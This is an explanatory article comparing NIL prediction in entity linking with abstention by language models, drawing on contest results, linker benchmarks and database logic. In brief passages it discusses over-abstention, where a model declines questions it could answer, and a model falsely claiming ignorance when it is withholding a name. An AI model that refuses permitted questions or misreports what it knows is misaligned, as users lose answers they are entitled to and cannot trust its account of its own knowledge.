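# NIL prediction in entity linking as a guide to when a language model should decline to name a person, place or organisation

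## What entity linking, NIL and abstention are

Entity linking matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, an explicit list of entities (such as people, places and organisations) with a description of each. Wikipedia and Wikidata are examples. Often no entry fits, and the matching program, called an entity linker, then returns a special output, NIL. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has a similar choice when someone asks about a person or a town it may have no information about. It can answer, ask which one the user means, or say that it does not know. Entity linkers have had explicit ways of declining since at least 2006, and researchers have tested them in public contests, so they are a natural source of guidance on when a language model should decline.

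### From a name to an entry, or to none

The name Peter Blackburn appears under the headline "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb" in a news report from Brussels dated 22 August 1996. English Wikipedia has entries for three men of that name: a bishop of Aberdeen who died in 1616, a nineteenth-century Conservative politician and an Australian badminton player born in 1968. The Peter Blackburn in the report is a different man, a journalist who has no entry, as Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learn to Not Link*.

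A linker works in three steps. It first finds the mention, the stretch of text that may refer to an entity. Whatever the mention refers to is its referent. Most systems leave this step to a separate tool, according to *Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020), a survey of linkers built on neural networks. The linker then retrieves candidates, entries that might be the referent, often because their titles or known aliases resemble the mention. For the linker in *HLTCOE Approaches to Knowledge Base Population at TAC 2009* (McNamee, Dredze and colleagues, 2009), the median was 15 candidates per name and the maximum was 2,772, for "Texas". Finally, the linker scores each candidate on how well it fits the mention and the surrounding text, and returns either the best one or NIL.

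Let E be the set of entries, m the mention and c its context. A linker without NIL is a function f(m, c) with values in E, and adding NIL extends the possible values to E ∪ {NIL}. When the referent has no entry, a linker without NIL is always wrong, however good its scores. For example, it links "Blackburn" to the entry for a bishop, a politician or a badminton player.

Zhu and colleagues also use the NIL label for phrases that name no entity, such as "the householder" in a passage on the stages of Hindu life, where the candidates are a film and a novel. Such phrases make up 83 per cent of the NIL cases in their data set. In a sample of NIL cases from AIDA, an older collection of annotated news reports, such phrases make up about 10 per cent, and entities missing from the knowledge base make up 73 per cent. Only the missing entities resemble an unknown person in a question to a language model,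 so success with phrases like "the householder" is weak evidence of how well a model will handle unknown people.

### How NIL became part of the task

*Using Encyclopedic Knowledge for Named Entity Disambiguation* (Bunescu and Paşca, 2006) describes a linker that used Wikipedia to tell apart people who share a name. In its example, one John Williams conducts a Star Wars concert, another loses a wrestling match and a third wins the Victoria Cross at Rorke's Drift. A program that pooled facts from several web pages without separating the three could output that the conductor fought in the battle. Wikipedia's page for the name listed 22 entities, but a web page may well be about a John Williams who is not among them. Bunescu and Paşca added one artificial entity to stand for everything outside Wikipedia, and their linker returned it unless the best candidate's score exceeded a fixed threshold.

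The problem reached many more research groups through the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. From 2009, TAC held contests in knowledge-base population, which means filling a knowledge base with facts drawn from text. A program that adds entries to a knowledge base has to detect which entities are missing, so TAC (2009) asked contestants to create a new identifier for any entity without an entry and to reuse it whenever that entity came up again.

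Each query consisted of a name and a document containing it. In *An Evaluation of Technologies for Knowledge Base Population*, the organisers' account of the first contest, McNamee, Dang and colleagues give the example of "DMC". In one document it is the DeLorean Motor Company and in another the rapper Darryl McDaniels, both of which had entries in the knowledge base. In a third it is the Detroit Medical Center, which had no entry, so the right output was NIL. NIL was the right output for 57 per cent of the 3,904 queries, so a program that always returned NIL would have scored 0.57, against 0.71 for the median submission and 0.82 for the best.

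The organisers deliberately looked for difficult names. *Wikipedia and the Web of Confusable Entities* (Simpson, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) describes how annotators began with 72 entities and then looked for others that might share a name with them. For example, "Chicago" can mean the city, the White Sox or the University of Chicago. About a third of the 560 entities in the final queries had an entry in the contest's knowledge base. Another third had no Wikipedia article. The remaining third had an article, but it was left out of the knowledge base because it had no usable infobox (the table of facts that many articles carry). NIL in these contests therefore meant only that an entity was missing from the knowledge base, not that it was obscure or did not exist.

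The 2010 contest kept the format. Radford, Hachey and colleagues, who took part, illustrate the difficulty in *Document-level Entity Linking* (2010) with the name "John Howard", which could refer to the subject of any of 26 Wikipedia entries or to someone less notable. The base rate of NIL, the share of queries for which no link is correct, was 55 per cent in that year's test data and only 28 per cent in the training data. Ji and Grishman report in *Knowledge Base Population* (2011) that the best system linked or declined correctly on 85.78 per cent of the queries.

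### Answering without a list

A language model can itself serve as part of a linker. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) give a model the text, the mention and sixteen retrieved candidates with their descriptions, and instruct it to reply with the number of the right candidate or with the words "None of the candidates". If we instead ask the same model who Peter Blackburn was, without giving it candidates, it has no entry to look up. Whatever it retained about any Peter Blackburn while learning to predict text is spread through its numerical parameters. It composes a reply from those parameters, and can do so fluently whether or not it retained anything about him.

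A model can also retain a fact without being able to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without search or other tools. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model also answered ordinary questions about it correctly, in different wordings and in both directions. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason first. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so the encoding rates may be lower for people whom hardly anyone has written about.

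Linkers can fail in a similar way. Polat and colleagues distinguish strict NIL, where the knowledge base lacks the entity, from cases where the entry exists but the retrieval step missed it.

### A name given, or a name wanted

A user asking about an entity can give its name and ask for facts (where did Oasis play their first show?) or describe it and ask for its name (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Calderon and colleagues make nearly the same division between direct and reverse questions, based on which of two entities came first in the source text, but a direct question can also have a name as its answer (who founded a given company?).

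Reverse questions were harder for almost every model in their study. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse, but the gap shrank from nine points to two when it reasoned before answering. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. A model may therefore fail to produce a name that it would have recognised, so "I don't know" is weaker evidence of missing knowledge in reply to a description than in reply to a name.

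The TAC contests also included slot filling, which, like entity linking, starts from a name. A program received the name of a person or organisation and had to find attributes such as birthplace, spouse or founder in a collection of documents. If the documents held nothing on an attribute, the right output was again NIL. This was usually the case in 2009, when only 39 of the 255 attributes that take a single value had a supported answer. A program that left everything blank would have scored 0.794, more than the best contestant's 0.779. McNamee and colleagues mention discussions about giving the empty attributes less weight, but note that keeping errors out of a knowledge base is important.

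NIL in slot filling differs from NIL in entity linking, since the program may have the right person and still lack her date of birth. A language model asked when someone was born can fail to identify the person or fail to know the date. The contests have no counterpart to questions in which the user gives only a description, because a linker uses the name to retrieve its candidates.

Even when a prompt gives the name, its wording affects how often a model invents an answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent terms and entities, found that models invented an answer in 33.4 per cent of cases when the prompt asked what the thing was, and in 16.2 per cent when it asked whether the thing existed.

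### Abstention and the errors on either side of it

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines it broadly as the refusal to answer a query. It gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no proper answer or is too ambiguous, the model is not confident enough of being right, or an answer would violate safety, privacy or some other value. NIL is unrelated to the third ground. It is comparable to abstention in a narrower sense, where a model declines to give the requested answer because it lacks the knowledge.

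According to Wen and colleagues, the usual way to make a model abstain is to estimate its confidence in its answer and withhold the answer if the estimate falls below a threshold. Calibration is how closely such confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred answers given with 70 per cent confidence are correct.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, pair it with risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong. If A is the set of answered questions out of N, and W the set of those answered wrongly, then

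coverage = |A| / N and risk = |W| / |A|.

They use an example to show why a single figure is not enough. Suppose one model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while another answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. Out of all questions, the first model gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05 against 8 per cent), but the second gives far more right ones (72 against 4.95 per cent). We cannot tell from either comparison which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99 per cent if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was surest of.

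Linkers can also err in both directions. A false link connects a mention to the wrong entry, and a false NIL declines to link a mention when the right entry exists. False links are more insidious, because any program that uses the output takes in false information. What counts as a false NIL is open to some dispute. When retrieval has missed the right entry, Polat and colleagues credit the language model for choosing none of the candidates, although for the linker as a whole that is a false NIL. Their pipeline with plain keyword retrieval has an F1 score (a combined measure of the errors, where 100 is a perfect score) of 86.3 if every abstention counts as a mistake, and 90.7 if justified abstentions earn credit.

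Research on language models uses similar measures. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the abstention rate, which is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. The over-abstention rate is in effect a rate of false NILs. Neither rate counts wrong answers to answerable questions, which in a linker would be false links. The two rates also tend to rise together. In *PhantomBench*, models that often abstained on things that do not exist also abstained relatively often on real things.

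NIL prediction and abstention are formally related. Sevgili and colleagues describe NIL prediction as classification with a reject option, and Zhang and colleagues describe abstention in language models as prediction with a reject option, where the model is the predictor. The proposed analogy pairs their parts as follows.

| Entity linker | Language model answering from its training |
|---|---|
| Mention and its context | Question with a name or a description |
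| Knowledge base | What the model learned in training |
| Entry exists, but retrieval misses it | Fact encoded, but not recalled |
| Candidate score | Confidence in an answer |
| NIL | "I don't know" |
| False link | Wrong or invented answer |
| False NIL | Abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly |

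## How entity linkers decide that no entry fits

An entity linker must have a rule for when to return NIL. Sevgili and colleagues list four common ones. The linker returns NIL if retrieval finds no candidates, if the best score is below a threshold, if a special NIL candidate gets the highest score, or if a separate classifier rejects the best candidate. A linker could also return NIL if the two best scores are too close together, though this rule is not on their list. Peter Blackburn, the journalist without an entry, is a useful test case for all five rules.

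### Five rules for the same name

Retrieval by name finds the bishop, the politician and the badminton player. Suppose the linker compares each of them with the news report and gives the politician a score of −1, the badminton player −3 and the bishop −5. (These scores are invented, as are all the others in this example.) The linker can turn a score s into a number between 0 and 1 in two ways. It can judge each candidate alone, with the sigmoid function

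σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

or judge the candidates against each other, with the softmax function

P(e) = exp s(e) / Σ exp s(e′),

where the sum runs over all candidates, so that the results add up to 1.

| Candidate | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax | Softmax with NIL added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician (died 1870) | −1 | 0.269 | 0.867 | 0.258 |
| Badminton player (born 1968) | −3 | 0.047 | 0.117 | 0.035 |
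| Bishop (died 1616) | −5 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| NIL | 0 | – | – | 0.702 |

The simplest rule is to return NIL if C(m), the set of candidates for the mention m, is empty. It does not help with Blackburn, because three namesakes have entries. It can also produce false NILs, since a search by title misses entities that people call by a nickname, such as "Big Blue" for IBM. Many newer linkers cannot use the rule because they always have candidates. They represent mentions and entries as vectors and retrieve a fixed number of nearest entries.

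With a threshold τ, the linker returns the best candidate ê only if its score is high enough:

output = ê if s(ê) ≥ τ, and NIL otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. On the sigmoid scale the politician gets 0.269, so the linker correctly returns NIL. On the softmax scale he gets 0.867, and the linker attributes a news report from 1996 to a man who died in 1870. Softmax only compares the candidates with one another. If we lower all three scores by the same amount, the softmax values stay the same, so they cannot show that all three candidates fit badly. A common training objective for linkers, which Sevgili and colleagues write as

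L = −s(e*) + log Σ exp s(e),

has the same property. It also takes for granted that there is a right entry, e*. A linker can therefore learn to rank candidates well without learning any level of score below which nothing fits.

The margin rule looks at the gap between the best candidate ê₁ and the runner-up ê₂:

output = ê₁ if s(ê₁) − s(ê₂) ≥ δ, and NIL otherwise.

For Blackburn the gap is −1 − (−3) = 2. If the required margin δ is 1, the linker again picks the politician, because he fits much better than the badminton player, although neither fits well. The rule can also cause false NILs when two entries resemble each other, because a small margin is better evidence that a name is ambiguous than that the right entry is missing. In one case that Polat and colleagues examined, "Asian Cup" referred to the 1996 tournament, and the candidates included both that tournament and the competition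 in general, with overlapping descriptions.

A linker can also rank NIL as one of the candidates. If NIL has a score of 0, as in the last column of the table, it wins with 0.702. When NIL's score is constant, as it was for Bunescu and Paşca's artificial entity, this method is equivalent to the threshold rule, because NIL wins exactly when every candidate scores below that constant. The two methods differ when the linker computes NIL's score from the mention and its context, because the threshold then varies from one mention to the next. For instance, a linker could learn that a name between a headline and a dateline usually belongs to a reporter without an entry, and give NIL a higher score there.

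The last method adds a classifier after the ranking. It takes the mention and the best candidate, along with further features such as the candidate's score or whether a separate name-recognition tool also found the mention, and outputs a probability that the link is right. Suppose the classifier uses the score and a variable d, which is 1 if the candidate died before the text appeared and 0 otherwise:

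P(link is right) = σ(s(ê) − 3d).

The politician gets σ(−4), or about 0.02, so the linker returns NIL. Even if his score were 0.4, which would pass a threshold of 0, the classifier would give him only 0.07. This method can use evidence that the ranking ignored, but someone has to supply examples of right and wrong links so that the classifier can learn its weights, such as the 3 in this formula.

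### A data set built around NIL

Zhu and colleagues tested the threshold rule on their own data set, NEL, which has many hard cases. They began with 1,000 Wikipedia entities that share a name with others, excluding any entity that accounts for more than half of the name's uses. For each name they sampled five passages where it links to an entry and five where it is plain text, since an unlinked name may have no entry. Three annotators chose the right candidate or NIL for each passage, and an expert settled the roughly 5 per cent of cases where they disagreed. To imitate entities too new to have an entry, the researchers then removed the right candidate from the list in a random tenth of the passages that had one.

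The result was 9,924 items with an average of 3.8 candidates per name. NIL is the right output for 33.57 per cent of the items, mostly because the mention is an ordinary phrase such as "the householder". The removed candidates also differ from the Blackburn case because they have Wikipedia articles, which the linkers' pretrained language models may well have been trained on.

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of a linker called BLINK. The bi-encoder turns the context c and the entry e into separate vectors and multiplies them, while the cross-encoder reads both texts together:

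s(c, e) = σ(f(c) · g(e)) for the bi-encoder,

s(c, e) = σ(W h([c, e]) + b) for the cross-encoder.

Here f, g and h are neural networks, and W and b are numbers that the linker learns. Both versions return NIL if no candidate reaches 0.5. During training, each passage-candidate pair is a separate example labelled "match" or "no match", so a NIL passage supplies only "no match" examples. A score of 0.5 therefore represents an estimated even chance of a match, which it would not under softmax.

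The researchers also built CLINK, which adds a comparison of types, such as person, place or film. Its score is a weighted average, λ s_text + (1 − λ) s_type, with λ set to 0.5 in the tests that include NIL. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on NEL and the AIDA news reports. "Linkable" mentions are those with a correct entry.

| Linker | NEL, linkable | NEL, NIL | NEL, all | AIDA, all, without NIL cases | AIDA, linkable | AIDA, NIL | AIDA, all |
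|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK bi-encoder | 72.27 | 88.59 | 77.74 | 82.61 | 64.54 | 69.59 | 65.01 |
| CLINK bi-encoder | 79.24 | 79.28 | 79.25 | 83.26 | 75.98 | 66.36 | 75.09 |
| BLINK cross-encoder | 84.09 | 88.89 | 85.70 | 87.49 | 83.08 | 45.16 | 79.58 |
| CLINK cross-encoder | 86.97 | 89.19 | 87.71 | 88.16 | 84.42 | 58.53 | 82.03 |

On AIDA, the BLINK cross-encoder's accuracy falls from 87.49 to 79.58 per cent when NIL mentions are included. About half of the fall comes from the NIL mentions themselves, of which it got only 45.16 per cent right. The percentages imply that about 9 per cent of the test mentions were NIL, so errors on them account for about 3.9 points. The other 4 points come from linkable mentions, on which accuracy dropped from 87.49 to 83.08 per cent. A linker that can return NIL will sometimes do so for a mention that has an entry. Some of the drop may also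 have other causes, since the researchers used different training settings with and without NIL for at least one model, CLINK.

The bi-encoder shows the same trade-off more strongly. It found more of the NIL cases in AIDA than any other linker in the table, but got only 64.54 per cent of the linkable mentions right.

Comparing types raised the cross-encoder's accuracy on AIDA's NIL mentions from 45.16 to 58.53 per cent. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples from NEL, a passage lists "Home Before Dark" among several films, but Wikipedia had an entry only for an album of that name. Both versions of BLINK and the CLINK bi-encoder linked the mention to the album, while the CLINK cross-encoder returned NIL. Types would help less with Peter Blackburn, because CLINK used only 14 broad types on AIDA, and the journalist and his three namesakes are all people.

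### Training without NIL cases, and with wrong ones

Zhu and colleagues also varied how many NIL examples the linkers saw in training. Without any, accuracy on NIL mentions fell steeply for all the linkers, especially the bi-encoders. With a quarter of the ordinary phrases (roughly 550 examples, given the size of NEL), accuracy recovered to a reasonable level. Further examples made little difference to the cross-encoders, but the bi-encoders continued to improve. When the only NIL examples were missing entities, accuracy was lower both on NIL mentions and overall.

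This suggests that a linker does not learn to decline by becoming good at linking, and that a few hundred examples can be enough to teach it to decline. However, the test items came from the same source as the training items, so the experiment does not show that a linker trained on phrases such as "the householder" would recognise that a journalist has no entry. The last result suggests that one kind of NIL case is a poor substitute for the other.

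Some mentions are also labelled NIL by mistake. Zhu and colleagues checked 300 AIDA mentions labelled NIL and found that some should have had a link. In the headline above Blackburn's name, for example, "EU" is labelled NIL although the European Union has an entry. "Reuters" and "Turkey" are mislabelled in the same way elsewhere. The paper's main text puts the error rate at about 10 per cent, but an appendix counts 50 of the 300, or 17 per cent. The higher figure fits better with the rest of the paper, in which missing entities and ordinary phrases make up 83 per cent of the sample. If the test mentions contain as many errors, even a perfect linker would score only about 83 per cent on AIDA's NIL cases. A linker trained on these labels would also have learned to reject some correct entries.

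Labels other than NIL contain errors too. *ChatEL* (2024), a paper on linking with chatbots, cites earlier work that found that at least 10 per cent of all entity labels on the news reports used in AIDA are probably wrong. Differences of a point or two between linkers on this collection therefore mean little.

### Asking a language model whether any candidate fits

Linkers built on large language models can decline without a numerical score, because the model can be prompted to judge whether any candidate fits. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) describes such a linker for historical texts, MHEL-LLaMo. A bi-encoder first retrieves between 20 and 50 candidates from Wikidata, and a lookup table adds a description, a type and the earliest known date for each. The linker then prompts a language model to judge whether the marked mention corresponds to any candidate,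 permitting only "yes" or "no". If the reply is "no", the linker returns NIL. If it is "yes", the linker prompts the model to choose the right candidate, and the model may still return an empty reply if none matches with high confidence.

For Peter Blackburn, the first prompt would contain the news report, its date and the three men's descriptions, and the right reply would be "no". To reply correctly, the model would only have to recognise that a seventeenth-century bishop, a Victorian politician and a badminton player are unlikely to have reported from Brussels in 1996, which requires no knowledge of the journalist.

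MHEL-LLaMo uses its threshold differently from Zhu and colleagues' linkers, to decide when to skip the language model. If the bi-encoder's best score reaches the threshold, the linker accepts that candidate at once, so the mention can never become NIL. Santini and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the bi-encoder's correct links in a labelled development set, so about half of those links would skip the language model. This saves computation, and it improved some results on newspapers. On music periodicals, which mention many obscure musicians and venues, it reduced the F1 score for Italian texts from 0.698 to 0.629. Santini and colleagues attribute this to the bi-encoder having seen too little about such people in training for its scores to be reliable. If they are right, high scores are least reliable for obscure people, who are also the most likely to be missing from the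 knowledge base.

The next table shows how well the best version of the linker found NIL cases in each data set. Precision is the share of its NIL outputs that were right, and recall is the share of true NIL cases that it found. The NIL share covers the whole data set, across languages.

| Data set (NIL share) | Language | Separate yes/no prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
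| HIPE-2020, newspapers (26%) | English | yes | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.746 |
| | French | no | 0.693 | 0.624 | 0.657 |
| | German | yes | 0.440 | 0.642 | 0.522 |
| NewsEye, newspapers (43%) | French | yes | 0.839 | 0.562 | 0.673 |
| | German | yes | 0.684 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| | Finnish | yes | 0.649 | 0.516 | 0.575 |
| | Swedish | yes | 0.679 | 0.184 | 0.289 |
| MHERCL, music periodicals (29%) | English | yes | 0.588 | 0.803 | 0.679 |
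| | Italian | yes | 0.558 | 0.800 | 0.657 |
| AJMC, classical commentaries (2%) | German | no | 0.103 | 0.429 | 0.167 |
| | English | no | 0.100 | 0.222 | 0.138 |
| | French | no | 0.091 | 0.222 | 0.129 |

The results vary widely. On the Swedish newspapers, the linker missed more than four fifths of the NIL cases. Santini and colleagues used a different language model for Swedish (Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) than for English, French, German and Italian (Mistral Small, with 24 billion), so either the language or the model could be responsible. On the classical commentaries, about nine in ten of the linker's NIL outputs were wrong. The recall figures for the commentaries are based on only about 26 NIL mentions in three languages.

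Santini and colleagues conclude that where NIL cases are common, it is better to ask in a separate prompt whether any candidate matches, because a model with a single combined prompt tends to pick one of the candidates. Their overall F1 scores only partly support this. When the language model handled every mention, the separate prompt raised F1 from 0.593 to 0.647 on NewsEye's French articles and from 0.672 to 0.723 on HIPE's English ones. On HIPE's German articles, where NIL cases are also common, at about a quarter of mentions, it lowered F1 from 0.615 to 0.587. On the commentaries, where almost every mention has an entry, the separate prompt did worse in all three languages.

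### "None of the candidates" as an option

Other linkers give the language model a list in which one option is that nothing fits. GenDecider, from 2024, was an early example. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) describes it as a language model fine-tuned to re-rank candidates, and the title of GenDecider's paper mentions "none of the candidates" judgments. It reached an average accuracy of 82.75 per cent on ZESHEL, a collection of texts from fan encyclopedias about subjects such as Star Trek and Lego. That figure does not measure how well it declines, because it covers only mentions whose right entry is among the candidates. The usual measure leaves out the 32 per cent of test mentions whose right entry is not among the 64 candidates that come with ZESHEL, although "none of the candidates" would be the correct answer for them.

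Haffoudhi and colleagues tested this ability more directly with their own linker, LELA. It retrieves candidates, narrows them down to ten and has a language model reason about which one fits. The model does this ten times, and LELA uses the most frequent choice. One test involved linking 1,824 mentions from job advertisements to ESCO, a list of occupational skills. For 813 of them, no entry was right, so a program that always answered "unknown" would have scored 44.57 per cent. None of the linkers in the comparison did as well, and the best version of LELA scored 39.36 per cent.

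LELA's results show that a high linking score is no evidence that a linker will decline when it should. LELA had its best result on ZESHEL, 83.11 per cent, with the model Magistral Small, but on ESCO the same model chose "none of the candidates" in only 5 to 7 per cent of the cases that required it. Qwen3-30B was weaker on ZESHEL, with 76.79 per cent, but declined correctly in up to 39 per cent of such cases on ESCO. The ESCO cases involve skills rather than names, and phrases such as "develop tools" have vaguer boundaries than people do, so these percentages may not carry over to people and places.

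Better retrieval can make declining harder. When LELA retrieved candidates by meaning instead of shared words, they included the right skill 95.6 per cent of the time, up from 80.8 per cent. But Qwen3-30B's success on cases with no right entry fell from 39 to 28 per cent. A likely reason is that the wrong candidates resembled the mention more closely.

Polat and colleagues, whose prompt also offers "None of the candidates", found something similar when they compared ways of retrieving candidates while keeping the language model the same. With keyword retrieval, the right entry was missing from the list for 9.6 per cent of mentions, and GPT-5.4-mini declined on 5.4 per cent. On average over nine data sets, it was right in 75 per cent of the cases where it declined, but it declined in only 45.3 per cent of the cases where it should have. With a retriever trained for the task, the right entry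 was missing for only 4.9 per cent of mentions, and these two figures fell to 59.1 and 35 per cent. Part of the fall in the first is to be expected, because there were fewer cases where declining was right.

With keyword retrieval, Qwen3-32B found more of the mentions that had no matching entry (51.9 per cent) but was right less often when it declined (63 per cent). Mistral-Nemo-12B, which Polat and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, found only 14.3 per cent of these mentions.

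All of these mentions refer to entities that have a Wikipedia entry, but retrieval missed it. A language model may know such an entity from its training and notice that it is not on the list. The journalist Peter Blackburn has no entry, so the model would probably have to rely on the descriptions of the other three men. Polat and colleagues leave entities without an entry for future work, so their figures may overstate how well the same models would handle Blackburn.

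### The order of the candidates

The order in which a prompt lists the candidates can greatly affect a small model's output, though it should have no effect. In *AGNUS LLM*, Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025) shuffled the same candidates ten times and had three models pick the candidate with the highest confidence. Depending on the order, the F1 score of Qwen 2.5 7B varied from 57.6 to 72.8 per cent, a range of 15.2 points. The range was 13.5 points for Llama 3 and 11.2 for Mistral.

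Changing how the models process the list removed the effect of candidate order. All candidates occupy the same positions in the input, and the model cannot relate one candidate to another while it reads them. Shuffling the candidates then left the scores unchanged, at about the average of the earlier runs. Order also had a smaller effect when the model wrote out its choice than when its confidence in each candidate was compared. When Mistral wrote out its choice, two runs with differently ordered candidates differed by 3.7 points on average.

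Noullet and colleagues' linker can return only listed candidates, so they did not measure how candidate order affects NIL prediction. But if order changes the confidence scores, it can also change whether they pass a threshold. Suppose the politician Peter Blackburn scores 0.2 when he is listed first and −0.2 when he is listed last. With a threshold of 0, the linker would wrongly link the mention to him in the first case and correctly return NIL in the second, given the same evidence.

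Larger models appear to be less sensitive to the order of the candidates. Haffoudhi and colleagues compared a random order on ZESHEL with one that puts the most promising candidates first. The random order lowered accuracy by 4.8 points for the smallest model they tested, which has 4 billion parameters, but by only 0.3 points for Magistral Small. On ESCO, they also moved the "none of the candidates" option to the beginning, the end or a random place in the list, and found no significant effect on accuracy for any of three models. Magistral Small rarely declined wherever the option appeared, so the option's position does not explain the model's low rate of declining.

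### A list, labels and a base rate

All these methods depend on an explicit list of entries. The list gives the linker descriptions to reject, and it lets people check whether NIL was right. Zhu and colleagues could create NIL cases by deleting entries. But a NIL label can become wrong when the list grows. Santini and colleagues examined 100 supposed errors by their linker and found that it had picked the right entity in 18 of them. Most of these were counted as errors because the data set labelled the mention NIL, although the entity has an entry in Wikidata. They attribute this to Wikidata's growth since the data set was annotated.

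The methods also need labelled cases, including NIL ones. A classifier learns its weights from these cases, and Zhu and colleagues' linkers did badly on NIL mentions without labelled NIL cases. Santini and colleagues call their linker unsupervised because they did not train it for the task, but they still used labelled development sets to choose its threshold and number of candidates.

Finally, whoever sets up a linker needs to know roughly how common NIL will be. A separate yes/no prompt often helped on newspapers, where a quarter or more of mentions had no entry, but hurt on commentaries, where almost all mentions had one. The best threshold also depends on how common NIL is.

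A language model that answers from its training has no such list. Before anyone can label its "I don't know" as right or wrong, they have to decide what it means for Peter Blackburn to be unknown to the model.

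## Deciding what counts as an unknown entity for a language model

Anyone who can work out what a mention refers to can check a NIL label by going through the candidates, as Zhu and colleagues' annotators did. This check does not work for a language model, because its parameters are not divided into entries, and outsiders cannot inspect the training text of most leading commercial models. The label "unknown" therefore has to depend on what the model can do. An entity is unknown if the model cannot recall reliable facts about it, whether or not the entity exists.

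### When a missing record means "no"

The computer scientist Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, examined when a missing record justifies a negative answer. His example is an airline's database. If it has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that the flight does not connect them. The rule behind this is the closed-world assumption: if a database DB does not prove a simple positive statement P, then P is false. In symbols,

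if DB ⊬ P, infer ¬P.

Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, P remains undecided. Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a to d, and a table of whom they teach. If someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, the closed-world answer is c and d, because no row pairs either of them with B. The open-world assumption gives an empty answer, because the table may be incomplete.

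The closed-world assumption is only safe if the records are complete. In Reiter's words, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge about its own flights. Concluding that someone does not exist requires a further assumption, that the individuals in the database are the only ones there are. Reiter (1981) calls this domain closure in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. Wikipedia does not satisfy domain closure, since the journalist Peter Blackburn existed without an entry.

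If a language model recalls nothing about Peter Blackburn, that supports the answer "I don't know", but not "there is no such person". The second answer depends on three inferences: that training left no trace of him in the parameters, that the training text therefore never mentioned him, and that he therefore does not exist. Each inference can fail, because models often cannot recall facts they have encoded, a passing mention may leave no usable trace, and even trillions of words of text omit most people who have ever lived.

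A model that knows a complete list can sometimes go further and say, for example, that no US president was called Peter Blackburn, because it can name them all. Without such a list, a model can go wrong even on a narrow question. Reiter shows that if a database records only that a or b has some property, a program that denies whatever it can't prove will deny both, which contradicts the record. A model that had narrowed an answer to two people would make the same mistake if it ruled out both because it could confirm neither.

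### Six cases behind one label

The label NIL can cover at least six situations, including its use in slot filling to mark a missing attribute. A language model should not respond to all of them in the same way.

| Case | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | The "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", a made-up name from *PhantomBench* | Say that it knows of no such festival and that the name may be wrong |
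| Real entity absent from training | A user's great-grandmother, whose name appears only in a parish register on paper | Say that it has no information about her |
| Entity seen too rarely to recall | Probably Peter Blackburn, the journalist | Say that it cannot recall anything reliable, and search if it can |
| Entity that arose after training ended | A band that formed last month | Say that it has no information and that its training ended before then |
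| Ordinary phrase mistaken for a name | "The householder" in a question about Hindu life | Explain the phrase |
| Known entity, unknown attribute | The birth year of Peter Blackburn, the bishop | Say who he was, and that it does not know when he was born |

The journalist probably belongs in the third row. Researchers have used the AIDA news reports for years, so a model may well have seen his name and the Brussels dateline but little else about him.

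A model may be unable to tell the first four cases apart. In *PhantomBench*, models abstained in similar ways on invented things and on rare real ones. The safest reply is one that is true in all four cases, such as "I have no reliable information about this", whereas "It does not exist" would be true only in the first. The model can add more if the question contains a clue. For example, if the user mentions a recent date, the model can usefully say when its training ended.

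The differences also affect how much a web search can help. A search may find a new band or an obscure journalist, but it will not find a name recorded only in a paper register. For an invented festival it will probably find nothing, which is useful evidence that the festival doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* notes that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain on invented things, probably because the search returns no matches.

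For the last two cases, a general "I don't know" would withhold something useful. A linker is right to return NIL for "the householder", but a language model can explain that the phrase refers to a stage of life. Developers who used linkers' NIL labels to teach a model when to abstain would teach it to decline such questions. With the bishop, the model should make clear that it lacks only his birth year. It should not say that nobody knows the year, because that is a claim about the historical record rather than about what the model can recall.

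### Knowing a name and withholding it

A model may also decline to name someone it could name. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks who it is. If the model recognises the face but withholds the name for privacy reasons, the person is not an unknown entity. The model can honestly reply that it will not identify people from photographs, but it would be false to say "I don't know".

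Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on privacy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment to safeguard individuals' privacy. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, which it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the commitment to privacy has probably carried over.

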